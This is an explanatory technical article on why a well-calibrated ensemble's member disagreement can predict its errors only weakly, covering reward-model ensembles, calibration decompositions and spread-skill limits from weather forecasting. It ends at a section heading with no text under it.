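# Why an ensemble can be well calibrated while its disagreement only weakly predicts its errors

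## Background: what an ensemble predicts and how its disagreement is measured

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and each model is called a member. For a new case, the mean of the members' outputs serves as the ensemble's answer, and practitioners take the spread of those outputs, or disagreement, as a sign of how far to trust that answer. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. The average probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but the members' disagreement correlated only weakly with the ensemble's errors.

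### Regressors and reward models

A neural regressor is a network that takes an input and outputs a real number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the energy of a molecule. In the plain version, training adjusts the network's weights until the squared gap between output and observed value is small on average. The result is a point estimate, with nothing attached about how far off it may be. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave each network two outputs instead, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and trained it to minimise

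log σ²(x) / 2 + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithm, so the loss is lowest when σ² is about as large as the network's typical squared error on similar inputs.

A reward model is a regressor for text. It gives a scalar score r to a response, and developers use the score to train a language model or to pick the best of several drafts. The training data are human comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two summaries than to grade one. Gleave and Irving built theirs in the usual way: they copied a pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a new one that outputs a single number, and trained the whole network further on the comparisons. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula,

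P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

### The score-offset problem

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so ensemble members can predict the same probability even when their raw scores differ widely. Suppose three members score responses A and B as (2, 1), (5, 4) and (−1, −2). Each has a gap of 1, so all three give A the same 73%. But their raw scores for A are 2, 5 and −1, which have a variance of 6. Measuring disagreement by the variance of raw scores would therefore give a high value even though the members' predictions are identical.

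Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the arbitrary constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each member's overall mean score is therefore not always enough. They add that medians and minimums across members become meaningless if the members' constants differ.

The effect is large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On a set of reasoning prompts, the median variance of the better response's raw score was 4.44, but the median variance of the gap between the better and worse responses' scores was 0.01. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from offsets that shifted both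 scores together. On ordinary chat prompts, the figures were 3.81 and 1.38, so a fair amount of real disagreement remained.

One remedy is to measure the spread of score gaps, or of the probabilities computed from them, instead of the spread of raw scores. The other is to fix the constant during training. Eisenstein and colleagues do this by adding a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))², which pulls the mean of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook this step. Readers need to know whether the constant was fixed before they interpret any reported disagreement between raw reward scores.

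### How members come to differ

If every member had the same starting weights and saw the same data in the same order, they would all end up identical apart from numerical noise. To make the members differ, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights and shuffle the training data separately for each. They train every member on the full dataset and use five members by default.

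They also tried the bootstrap, an older statistical method that gives each member its own dataset by drawing N times with replacement from the N examples. It made performance worse in their experiments. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks need a lot of data. Gleave and Irving used a related method that gives each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member, so each member trains on about half the comparisons.

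Five separate networks need five times as much compute as one, which is a problem when each is a large language model. Designs that need less compute share most of the network. One design adds several small output networks, or heads, to a single pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. *RewardUQ* trains such heads with a penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting point, so that they do not all converge to the same solution. Other designs give each member a small set of extra weights inside a shared model (a LoRA adapter), or switch off random units at prediction time and treat each random pattern as a member (Monte Carlo dropout).

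Building an ensemble takes the most compute when each member has its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each model five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they could group into ensembles whose members share a pretrained model and ensembles whose members do not.

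How much the members disagree also depends on settings chosen for other reasons. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and initialisation among them. So we can't tell how much error a standard deviation of, say, 0.1 across members implies without checking it against actual errors.

### The average prediction and three measures of disagreement

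The M members of an ensemble give probabilities p₁, …, p_M to "A preferred to B", and the average prediction is their mean, p̄. One could instead average the score gaps and apply the sigmoid to the result. If two members give 99% and two give 90%, the mean probability is 94.5%, but the mean gap corresponds to 97%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that this choice shifts both confidence and calibration. Below, p̄ is always the mean of the probabilities.

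Three measures of disagreement are in common use:

- the variance of the members' raw outputs, which for a reward model should mean score gaps or centred scores;
- the variance of the members' probabilities, which Gleave and Irving used;
- the mutual information, H(p̄) minus the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M).

Here H is the entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. The mutual information is the average amount of information the label would give about which member had generated it. If all members give the same probability, the label gives no such information, so the mutual information is zero.

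Four invented pairs of responses, each with four members, show how the measures behave. Variances here divide by the number of members.

| Pair | Members' probabilities | Average | Variance of score gaps | Variance of probabilities | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild spread | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
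| Contradictory | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.83 | 0.160 | 0.531 |
| Confident | 0.99, 0.99, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.945 | 1.44 | 0.002 | 0.032 |

The undecided pair and the contradictory pair have the same average. Heiss and colleagues compare them to a patient whose doctors all say they cannot tell and a patient whose doctors give opposing diagnoses. Both patients should be uncertain, but the sensible next step is different for each, and the average alone doesn't show which situation a patient is in.

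The members disagree more on the mild pair when disagreement is measured by variance of probabilities, but more on the confident pair when it is measured by variance of score gaps or by mutual information. The sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so large differences in score become tiny differences in probability there. Two studies of "disagreement" may therefore rank the same cases differently, and the correlation between disagreement and error depends on the measure used.

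Mutual information also has a known weakness. Gillis and Trappenberg report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that it stays low when members give spread-out but distinct predictions. In the mild pair, for example, one member predicts 80% and the other 60%, but mutual information is close to zero.

For an ordinary regressor, the variance of the members' outputs measures disagreement without these complications. If four members predict 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 12.0, their mean is 10.5 and their variance is 0.77.

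### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning borrows the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from statistics. The standard introduction is *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise, is randomness in the outcome that remains even when the true probabilities are known. If two summaries are about equally good, different people will choose differently, and no model can reliably predict an individual choice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable further data could remove it. A reward model trained only on summaries of personal anecdotes has high epistemic uncertainty about summaries of a court ruling.

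Disagreement is supposed to measure only epistemic uncertainty. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If every ensemble member is trained to bet on the outcome, all of them will bet on heads. This lack of disagreement is correct because there is no doubt that heads is the best bet, even though the outcome of the toss is uncertain.

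The law of total variance makes the split exact. For an outcome y and an input x,

Var(y | x) = average over members of Var(y | x, member) + variance over members of E(y | x, member).

The average of the members' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, which is the disagreement, represents epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) describe both this decomposition and an entropy version in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. In the entropy version, the average member entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part.

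For a yes-or-no label, the law becomes p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m. The contradictory pair gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so most of its uncertainty counts as epistemic. The undecided pair gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so all of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the regression example, if each member also predicts a noise variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 0.77 = 1.77.

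Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found that the spread of point predictions alone gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also learned the noise variance. Reward models treat noise slightly differently. As *RewardUQ* explains, under the Bradley-Terry formula the underlying score is fixed and only the person's choice is random, so any spread in properly centred scores counts as epistemic.

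Both terms are computed only from the members' outputs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies the variance measure to forecasts of El Niño, counts it as an advantage that the measure can be computed without knowing the true outcome. But this also means that neither term is checked against the truth. If all four members predict 50% and the true probability is 90%, the disagreement is zero and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to label noise.

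The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the equations suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds several incompatible definitions of both terms in the literature. The distinction is hard to draw partly because what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell within a month and others don't, which looks like chance until location is added as an input. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of ensembles that predict physical motion, makes the general point that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise for that model, even if the quantity is knowable.

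The definition above specifies "suitable" further data because the data that would help may have to come from somewhere new. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit. A million more examples at input 0 would reveal nothing about that bit, but one example at input 1 would reveal it. The common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, would exclude the uncertainty at input 1, although it plainly comes from ignorance and the true mutual information between the hidden bit and the label is a full bit.

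### What people want disagreement for

The oldest use of ensemble disagreement is choosing what to label. Human comparisons are expensive. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 of them, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. If disagreement indicates what the model has yet to learn, the money should go to pairs like the contradictory one in the table. The model learns little from another opinion on a pair that splits human raters evenly if the ensemble members already agree on it.

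Disagreement can also be used to make optimisation more cautious. A system that searches for the highest-scoring response tends to find responses whose scores are erroneously high. Among other rules, Eisenstein and colleagues test subtracting the standard deviation across members from the average score, which lowers the scores of responses on which the members disagree. A system can also hand a case to a person, or decline to answer, when the disagreement passes a threshold.

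For labelling and deferral, disagreement only has to rank the cases correctly, with the most disagreement where the average prediction is furthest from the truth. For a penalty, it must also have the right scale, because the penalty subtracts the disagreement from the score. If the disagreement is ten times too small, the penalty will have almost no effect, even if the disagreement ranks every response correctly.

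## What calibration of the average prediction does and does not say

An ensemble's average prediction is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same probability, the outcome occurs at that rate. For comparisons, with Y = 1 when the person prefers response A, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | p̄ = p) = p, for every p that the ensemble outputs.

Calibration of the average prediction depends on the members' outputs p₁, …, p_M only through their mean. The members of a perfectly calibrated ensemble may therefore agree everywhere, or disagree more where the ensemble's errors are smaller.

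The condition is also easy to meet. Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that a model satisfies it by predicting the overall frequency of the outcome for every input. When the inputs are pairs of responses to compare, that frequency depends on which response comes first, so *RewardUQ* counts each test pair twice, once in each order, with the label flipped. On such a test set, a reward model that has learned nothing and gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated.

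### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability and plots each bin's observed frequency against its mean prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 40 of 200 test cases fall in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.72, and the outcome occurs in 30 of the 40. The observed frequency is 0.75, so the bin adds 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 to the ECE.

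Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, so binning biases the measured calibration error downwards (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022, *Beyond calibration*). A low ECE from a few wide bins is therefore weak evidence even about calibration.

The usual calibration test for a regressor is interval coverage. A stated 90% interval should contain the observed value 90% of the time, and other levels should match in the same way. Disagreement among the members affects coverage because the interval's width normally comes from the total variance, which includes the disagreement. If the members disagree far too little, the intervals may be too narrow, and the coverage test can detect this.

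But coverage is still an average over cases. Suppose a regressor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half the cases and 3 on the other half. An interval of ±3.85 around every prediction covers nearly 100% of the values in the easy cases and 80% in the hard ones, or 90% overall. The intervals are calibrated at the 90% level even though they don't indicate which cases are hard.

*RewardUQ* uses a calibration score for preference probabilities. The score builds upper and lower bounds from the members' spread and penalises a lower bound above the observed frequency or an upper bound below it. Very wide bounds incur no penalty, so this score too can be perfect when the spread is unrelated to error.

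### Two ensembles with the same reliability diagram

A hypothetical set of 300 comparisons has three groups of 100. The true probability that a person prefers A is 0.9 in group one, 0.7 in group two and 0.5 in group three. Two ensembles have two members each, and in both, the members' predictions average 0.7 on every comparison.

| Group | True probability | Average prediction | Model error | Members of A | Disagreement in A | Members of B | Disagreement in B |
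|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 |

In expectation, people prefer A in 90 + 70 + 50 = 210 of the 300 comparisons, or 70%. Both ensembles are therefore perfectly calibrated, and both reliability diagrams have a single point at (0.7, 0.7). But in ensemble A, disagreement, measured as the standard deviation across the two members, equals the model error on every case, so their rank correlation is 1. In ensemble B, the members disagree only where the average is right, so the rank correlation is −1. Someone who sent the high-disagreement cases to human labellers would find all of the errors with ensemble A and none of them with ensemble B.

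Labels alone can't distinguish the two ensembles either if each comparison has only one label. In both ensembles, people prefer A in 70% of the high-disagreement cases and 70% of the low-disagreement cases, because the errors in groups one and three go in opposite directions and cancel. Testing whether disagreement predicts error requires some other information about the true probabilities.

An ensemble can also be poorly calibrated while its disagreement ranks its errors perfectly. Suppose its average prediction is 0.8 in each of three equal groups whose true probabilities are 0.75, 0.7 and 0.5. The outcome occurs 65% of the time, so the ECE is 0.15. The model errors are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. If the members' standard deviations are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, disagreement puts the groups in the same order as their errors.

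Now suppose someone corrects the calibration by lowering every average prediction to 0.65. The ECE falls to zero and the mean error falls from 0.15 to 0.1. But the errors are now 0.1, 0.05 and 0.15, which changes their ranking, and their rank correlation with the members' original spread drops from 1 to 0.5. So improving an ensemble's calibration can make its members' disagreement a worse predictor of its errors.

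### Calibration, refinement and grouping loss

The error that calibration misses has a name and a formula. The Brier score of a set of predictions is their mean squared distance from the outcomes, (p̄ − Y)². Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split it into three parts. Let q be the true probability given everything in the input, and let c be the frequency of the outcome among all cases that share the same prediction. Then

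Brier score = E[(p̄ − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when the average prediction is calibrated. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probability among cases that the model gives the same prediction. The third is label noise. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) combines the grouping loss and label noise into a single refinement error, so that the Brier score is calibration error plus refinement error.

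In the three-group example, the terms are 0, 0.0267 and 0.1833 for both A and B, which sum to 0.21. An ensemble that correctly predicted 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the three groups would also have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.1833.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a corresponding split for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the logarithmic loss that reward models minimise, the grouping loss is the information about the label that is in the input but not in the prediction.

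If the average prediction is calibrated, c equals p̄, and the grouping loss is exactly the mean squared model error, which is the error that disagreement is supposed to detect. A low ECE does not limit this loss, which can be as large as the whole variance of the true probabilities.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the danger with a calibrated cancer-risk model that gives a group of patients a probability of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. Such variation is hard to measure in real networks because nobody knows the true probabilities. Their method uses a decision tree to divide cases with similar scores into regions of the network's internal representation, then compares the outcome frequencies between regions. Once corrected for sampling noise and binning, the differences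 give a lower bound on the grouping loss.

They applied it to 15 pretrained image classifiers. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration had fixed their reliability diagrams. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method found little or none. In a language model trained to recognise five topics, it also detected grouping loss on five unseen topics but not on the familiar ones. These were single networks, not ensembles, and the method gives only a lower bound, so a result near zero doesn't prove that the loss is absent. Still, the evidence suggests that calibration is least informative about individual cases when the inputs are unfamiliar, which is when people most want disagreement to predict errors.

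Recalibration can't separate group one from group three, because it applies the same correction to every case with the same prediction. In simulations by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, recalibration reduced the first term of the Brier score to close to zero but left the grouping loss essentially unchanged. Giving the model a second informative input reduced the grouping loss substantially.

### What averaging does to confidence

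Many papers report that ensembles are better calibrated than single networks. This is usually because single networks are overconfident and averaging lowers confidence. It does not mean that disagreement between the members shows where they are wrong.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, make the effect exact for yes-or-no outcomes. They define a score

D(p) = E[(Y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)],

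the actual squared error minus the squared error that the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. D is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. (Zero does not guarantee calibration, because overconfidence on some cases can offset underconfidence on others.) If disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, their result for an equally weighted ensemble amounts to

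D(p̄) = average of D(p₁), …, D(p_M) − 2 × average disagreement.

If every member is calibrated, the first term on the right is zero. Unless the members are identical, D(p̄) is then negative and the average is underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds the same factor of two for a broad family of scores that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities.

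Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a small example in which two members each predict either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common. When both predict 0.25 the outcome never occurs, when both predict 0.75 it always occurs, and when they differ it occurs half the time. Each member is perfectly calibrated, because when it predicts 0.25, for example, the outcome occurs a quarter of the time, the mean of 0 and 0.5. But when the members agree, their average is 0.25 where it should be 0, or 0.75 where it should be 1. The average matches the outcome's frequency only when the members disagree, because their agreement is evidence that the average does not reflect.

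For problems with many classes, Wu and Gales consider top-label calibration, which compares a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its most likely class, with how often that class is correct. No member can give the ensemble's chosen class a higher probability than it gives its own most likely class, so the ensemble's confidence is at most the members' average confidence. If overall confidence equalled overall accuracy for the ensemble and every member, the ensemble could be no more accurate than its average member. But ensembles usually are more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, Wu and Gales calibrated the members first and found that the ensembles were underconfident for all three network designs they plotted. Averaging does preserve a much weaker property. If each member's mean probability for every class matches the class's overall frequency,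 the ensemble's does too.

The regression case is similar. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with a proof that any nontrivial mixture of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) illustrates averaging with two bell curves centred on 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their mixture has a variance of 3.25, of which 2.25 comes from the distance between the two means. Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.8, and its intervals are much wider than either curve's.

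The formula for D also applies to the ensembles that practitioners report, in which the average is calibrated and the members disagree. The members of such an ensemble must be overconfident on average, by twice the average disagreement. In ensemble A above, the average variance is 0.0267 and the members' average D is 0.0533. So calibration ties disagreement to the members' overconfidence, but only in total over all cases. The formula does not depend on which cases the members disagree about.

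Averaging worsens calibration when the members are not overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained image classifiers with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, single models that used dropout had an ECE of 4.92%, and their ensemble had 9.05%. To correct this, they average the predictions first and then use held-out labels to fit a temperature, a single constant that makes all the averaged probabilities more or less extreme. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE compared with a standard ensemble. Because the correction leaves the members' outputs and their disagreement unchanged, a low ECE obtained this way is evidence about the fitted temperature, not about the disagreement.

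Heiss and colleagues object that a single temperature cannot fix a model that is overconfident far from its training data and underconfident near it, even though such a model can be calibrated on average. They fit two constants. One rescales every member's logits (the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities), and the other stretches or shrinks the members' logits around their mean. The second constant has the most effect where the members already disagree, and it lets the average prediction reflect that disagreement. But it doesn't change which cases the members disagree on most, so it can't correct members that disagree on the wrong ones.

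### When disagreement equals error on average

A well-known result seems to contradict this. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two networks chose different labels for unlabelled test images. That rate nearly equalled the test error, which is the share of test images that a single network got wrong. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, the disagreement rate averaged 30.7% and the test error 33.7%. The disagreement rate also followed small changes in error when they varied the networks' width, depth and batch size. They attributed the match between disagreement and error to the calibration of ensembles.

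The theorem behind it concerns votes. Let v_k(x) be the share of all possible training runs that choose class k for input x. The condition, which they call class-wise calibration, is

P(Y = k | v_k(X) = v) = v, for every class k and every vote share v.

If an ensemble's vote shares are calibrated for each class, the expected disagreement rate between two independent runs equals the expected test error of one run. (The weaker condition of calibration pooled across classes is enough.) For two classes, we can prove this one vote share at a time. Among inputs where a share v of the runs chooses class 0, two runs differ with probability v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v = 2v(1 − v). By calibration, a share v of these inputs belongs to class 0, where a random run errs with probability 1 − v. The remaining 1 − v belong to class 1, where it errs with probability v. The error rate is therefore v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v,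 which is also 2v(1 − v). Since the two rates match at every vote share, they match overall.

Disagreement and error rates do not match on individual inputs. With v = 0.7, two runs disagree with probability 0.42 on every input, but a random run errs with probability 0.3 if the label is class 0 and 0.7 if it is class 1. Similarly, suppose 70% of runs vote for A on all 300 comparisons. The chance that two runs disagree is then 0.42 in all three groups. The chance that a run's vote differs from the person's choice is 0.34 in group one, 0.42 in group two and 0.5 in group three. These error rates average 0.42, as the theorem requires, but the disagreement rate is the same in every group, so it cannot be used to rank them by error. Jiang and colleagues note that in practice many inputs have more disagreement than error, many others have less, and the differences balance out.

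"Error" here means one network's rate of mistakes against the labels, so it includes label noise, unlike model error, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem isn't really about disagreement between models. The expected rate equals one minus the sum of the squared average probabilities, or 2p̄(1 − p̄) with two classes, so it depends on the members only through their average prediction. The same quantity can be computed for a single network by drawing two labels at random from its predicted probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers that case. The rate therefore measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. The undecided and contradictory pairs from the previous section both get a rate of 0.5, although only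 the contradictory pair's members disagree.

They also call the method circular. The disagreement rate is appealing because it estimates error without labels, but the guarantee holds only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version. They also bound the gap between disagreement and error by a measure of calibration error, but the bound is loose. For the networks with different starting weights, it is about 0.098, while the actual gap is 0.030.

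Calibration on one dataset doesn't guarantee calibration on new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on that dataset and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included cases with higher disagreement rates, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. But the test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, so the relationship that Jiang and colleagues observed held up better than their explanation for it. This relationship is useful for estimating how many errors a classifier will make on a batch of unlabelled images. Identifying the misclassified images requires a disagreement signal that varies with model error from case to case, which calibration doesn't provide.

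## How closely disagreement can track error in an ideal ensemble

The usual way to test whether disagreement predicts error is to correlate the two across many cases. Researchers sometimes read the result as a score out of 1. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), for example, describes a rank correlation of 1 as perfect agreement and treats higher values as better. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a good value below 1. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) cites one chemistry group that took rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that its uncertainties were a useful guide to error. Another group got 0.52 and concluded that the ranking of its uncertainties was not a good approximation to the ranking of its errors.

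Weather forecasters ran into this problem decades ago. A forecasting centre runs its weather simulation many times, often from slightly different starting conditions, and treats the runs as members of an ensemble. Forecasters call the disagreement between runs spread, and they hoped a large spread would warn of a large error. Grimit and Mass report in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* that the observed relationship between spread and error is usually very scattered, with correlations generally below 0.6 or 0.7. Even an ideal ensemble would show much of that scatter.

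### One error per case

In an ideal ensemble, the true value behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. If a large ideal ensemble has a standard deviation of s on some case, the error of its average prediction is a random draw from a distribution with the same standard deviation, so it can be close to zero even when s is large. The American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* glossary entry explains that the correlation between spread and error may be low even for a perfect model because spread estimates the expected size of the error, not its size in an individual case.

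Suppose an ideal ensemble's errors are normally distributed, and its spread is r times as large on one case as on another. The chance that the first case also has the larger error is (2/π) × arctan(r). That chance is 80% with three times the spread, 70% with twice the spread, and 56% with 1.2 times the spread, compared with 50% when the spreads are equal.

Rasmussen and colleagues demonstrate the effect with ten simulated cases of steadily increasing standard deviation. The rank correlation between standard deviation and absolute error was 0.56 when they drew one error for each case, and 1.0 when they drew 100 errors for each case and averaged their absolute sizes, although the uncertainties were exactly right both times. A real test set has only one error per case, and *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) points out that a perfect correlation would then require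 each uncertainty to match the size of the actual error.

### Deriving the ceiling

Grimit and Mass credit Houtekamer with working out the limit in 1993. The error on a case can be written as s × z, where z is a standard normal draw independent of s.

The average size of z is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the average absolute error on cases with spread s is 0.80 × s. It follows that

Cov(s, |error|) = √(2/π) × Var(s).

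The mean squared error over all cases is E(s²), and the mean absolute error is √(2/π) × E(s). The variance of the absolute error is therefore

Var(|error|) = E(s²) − (2/π) × E(s)².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(s, |error|) = √(2/π) × √(Var(s) / Var(|error|)).

To get a number from this, we need to know how much the spread varies from case to case. Houtekamer's model assumes that log s is normally distributed with standard deviation b. Then E(s)² / E(s²) = exp(−b²), and the ceiling is

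corr(s, |error|) = √(2/π) × √((1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) × exp(−b²))).

The table gives this ceiling for several values of b, along with the ceilings for two other common measures. The second column compares the spread on a case one standard deviation above the mean of log s with the spread on a case one standard deviation below it.

| b | Ratio of high to low spread | Spread and absolute error | Variance and squared error | Rank correlation |
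|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1 |

Grimit and Mass put b between 0.3 and 0.5 for typical weather ensembles. In that range, an ideal ensemble's disagreement would have a correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 with its error.

### Why the variation in spread matters so much

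At b = 0.1, the expected error is nearly the same size in every case, so almost all the variation in the actual errors comes from the random draws, which the spread can't predict. If s were exactly constant, the correlation would be zero or undefined, even if s were the right size.

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, used this kind of reasoning to conclude that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill. The correlation should be larger where spread varies more from day to day, and spread should be most useful when it is very large or very small for the location. In operational forecasts from the US weather service, they found that the strength of the relationship differed from place to place along with the variability of the spread.

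Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, measured how much the squared error of European forecasts made several weeks ahead rose with the ensemble variance. The ideal slope is 1, and over northern Europe it was about 0.6 or more with 50 members. Over eastern Canada, spread carried little or no information about error, even with 100 members. They attribute this to the lack of slow weather patterns there that would make some periods more predictable than others.

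The same applies to neural networks. If every test case resembles the training data about equally closely, a good ensemble will be about equally uncertain on all of them, and its disagreement will correlate weakly with its errors. Adding unfamiliar cases to the test set can raise the correlation without any change to the ensemble. The correlation therefore depends on both the ensemble and the test set, so it can't be compared directly between studies that use different test sets.

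A single correlation coefficient can also obscure a relationship that holds only at the extremes. *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.27 between spread and error for a network that predicts how cracks grow, using ten sampled predictions per case. Among the three quarters of crack pixels with the lowest spread, spread had little or no relationship to error, but pixels with the highest spread reliably had large errors. Such an ensemble could help refer the worst cases to a person, but not rank the rest.

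### The ceiling depends on the correlation

Jewson's *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* lists four common versions of the correlation, which pair the absolute or squared error with the standard deviation or variance. Their maximum values differ. Squaring gives more weight to the few largest errors, whose exact size is mostly luck, so the correlation between variance and squared error cannot exceed √(1/3), or about 0.58, under the assumptions above.

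Nor does the formula give the ceiling for a rank correlation. Taking logarithms shows why:

log |error| = log s + log |z|.

The second term has the same distribution on every case. As b grows, differences in log s become much larger than differences in that term, so the errors fall into almost the same order as the spreads and the rank correlation approaches 1. The ordinary correlation rises no higher than 0.80 because the cases with the largest spreads dominate its calculation, and the random factor z still multiplies those spreads. At moderate values of b, however, the rank correlation has the lower upper limit.

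The last column of the table comes from a numerical calculation for normal errors and log-normal spreads. Real spreads rarely follow such a simple distribution, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling by simulation. Rasmussen and colleagues treat each case's stated uncertainty as correct, draw a random error from the distribution it implies, and compute the rank correlation between the uncertainties and the simulated errors. They repeat this about 1,000 times and take the mean. In the chemical data they studied, the largest uncertainties were roughly three times the smallest. For standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, the simulated rank correlation was only 0.31.

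### Noise from having few members

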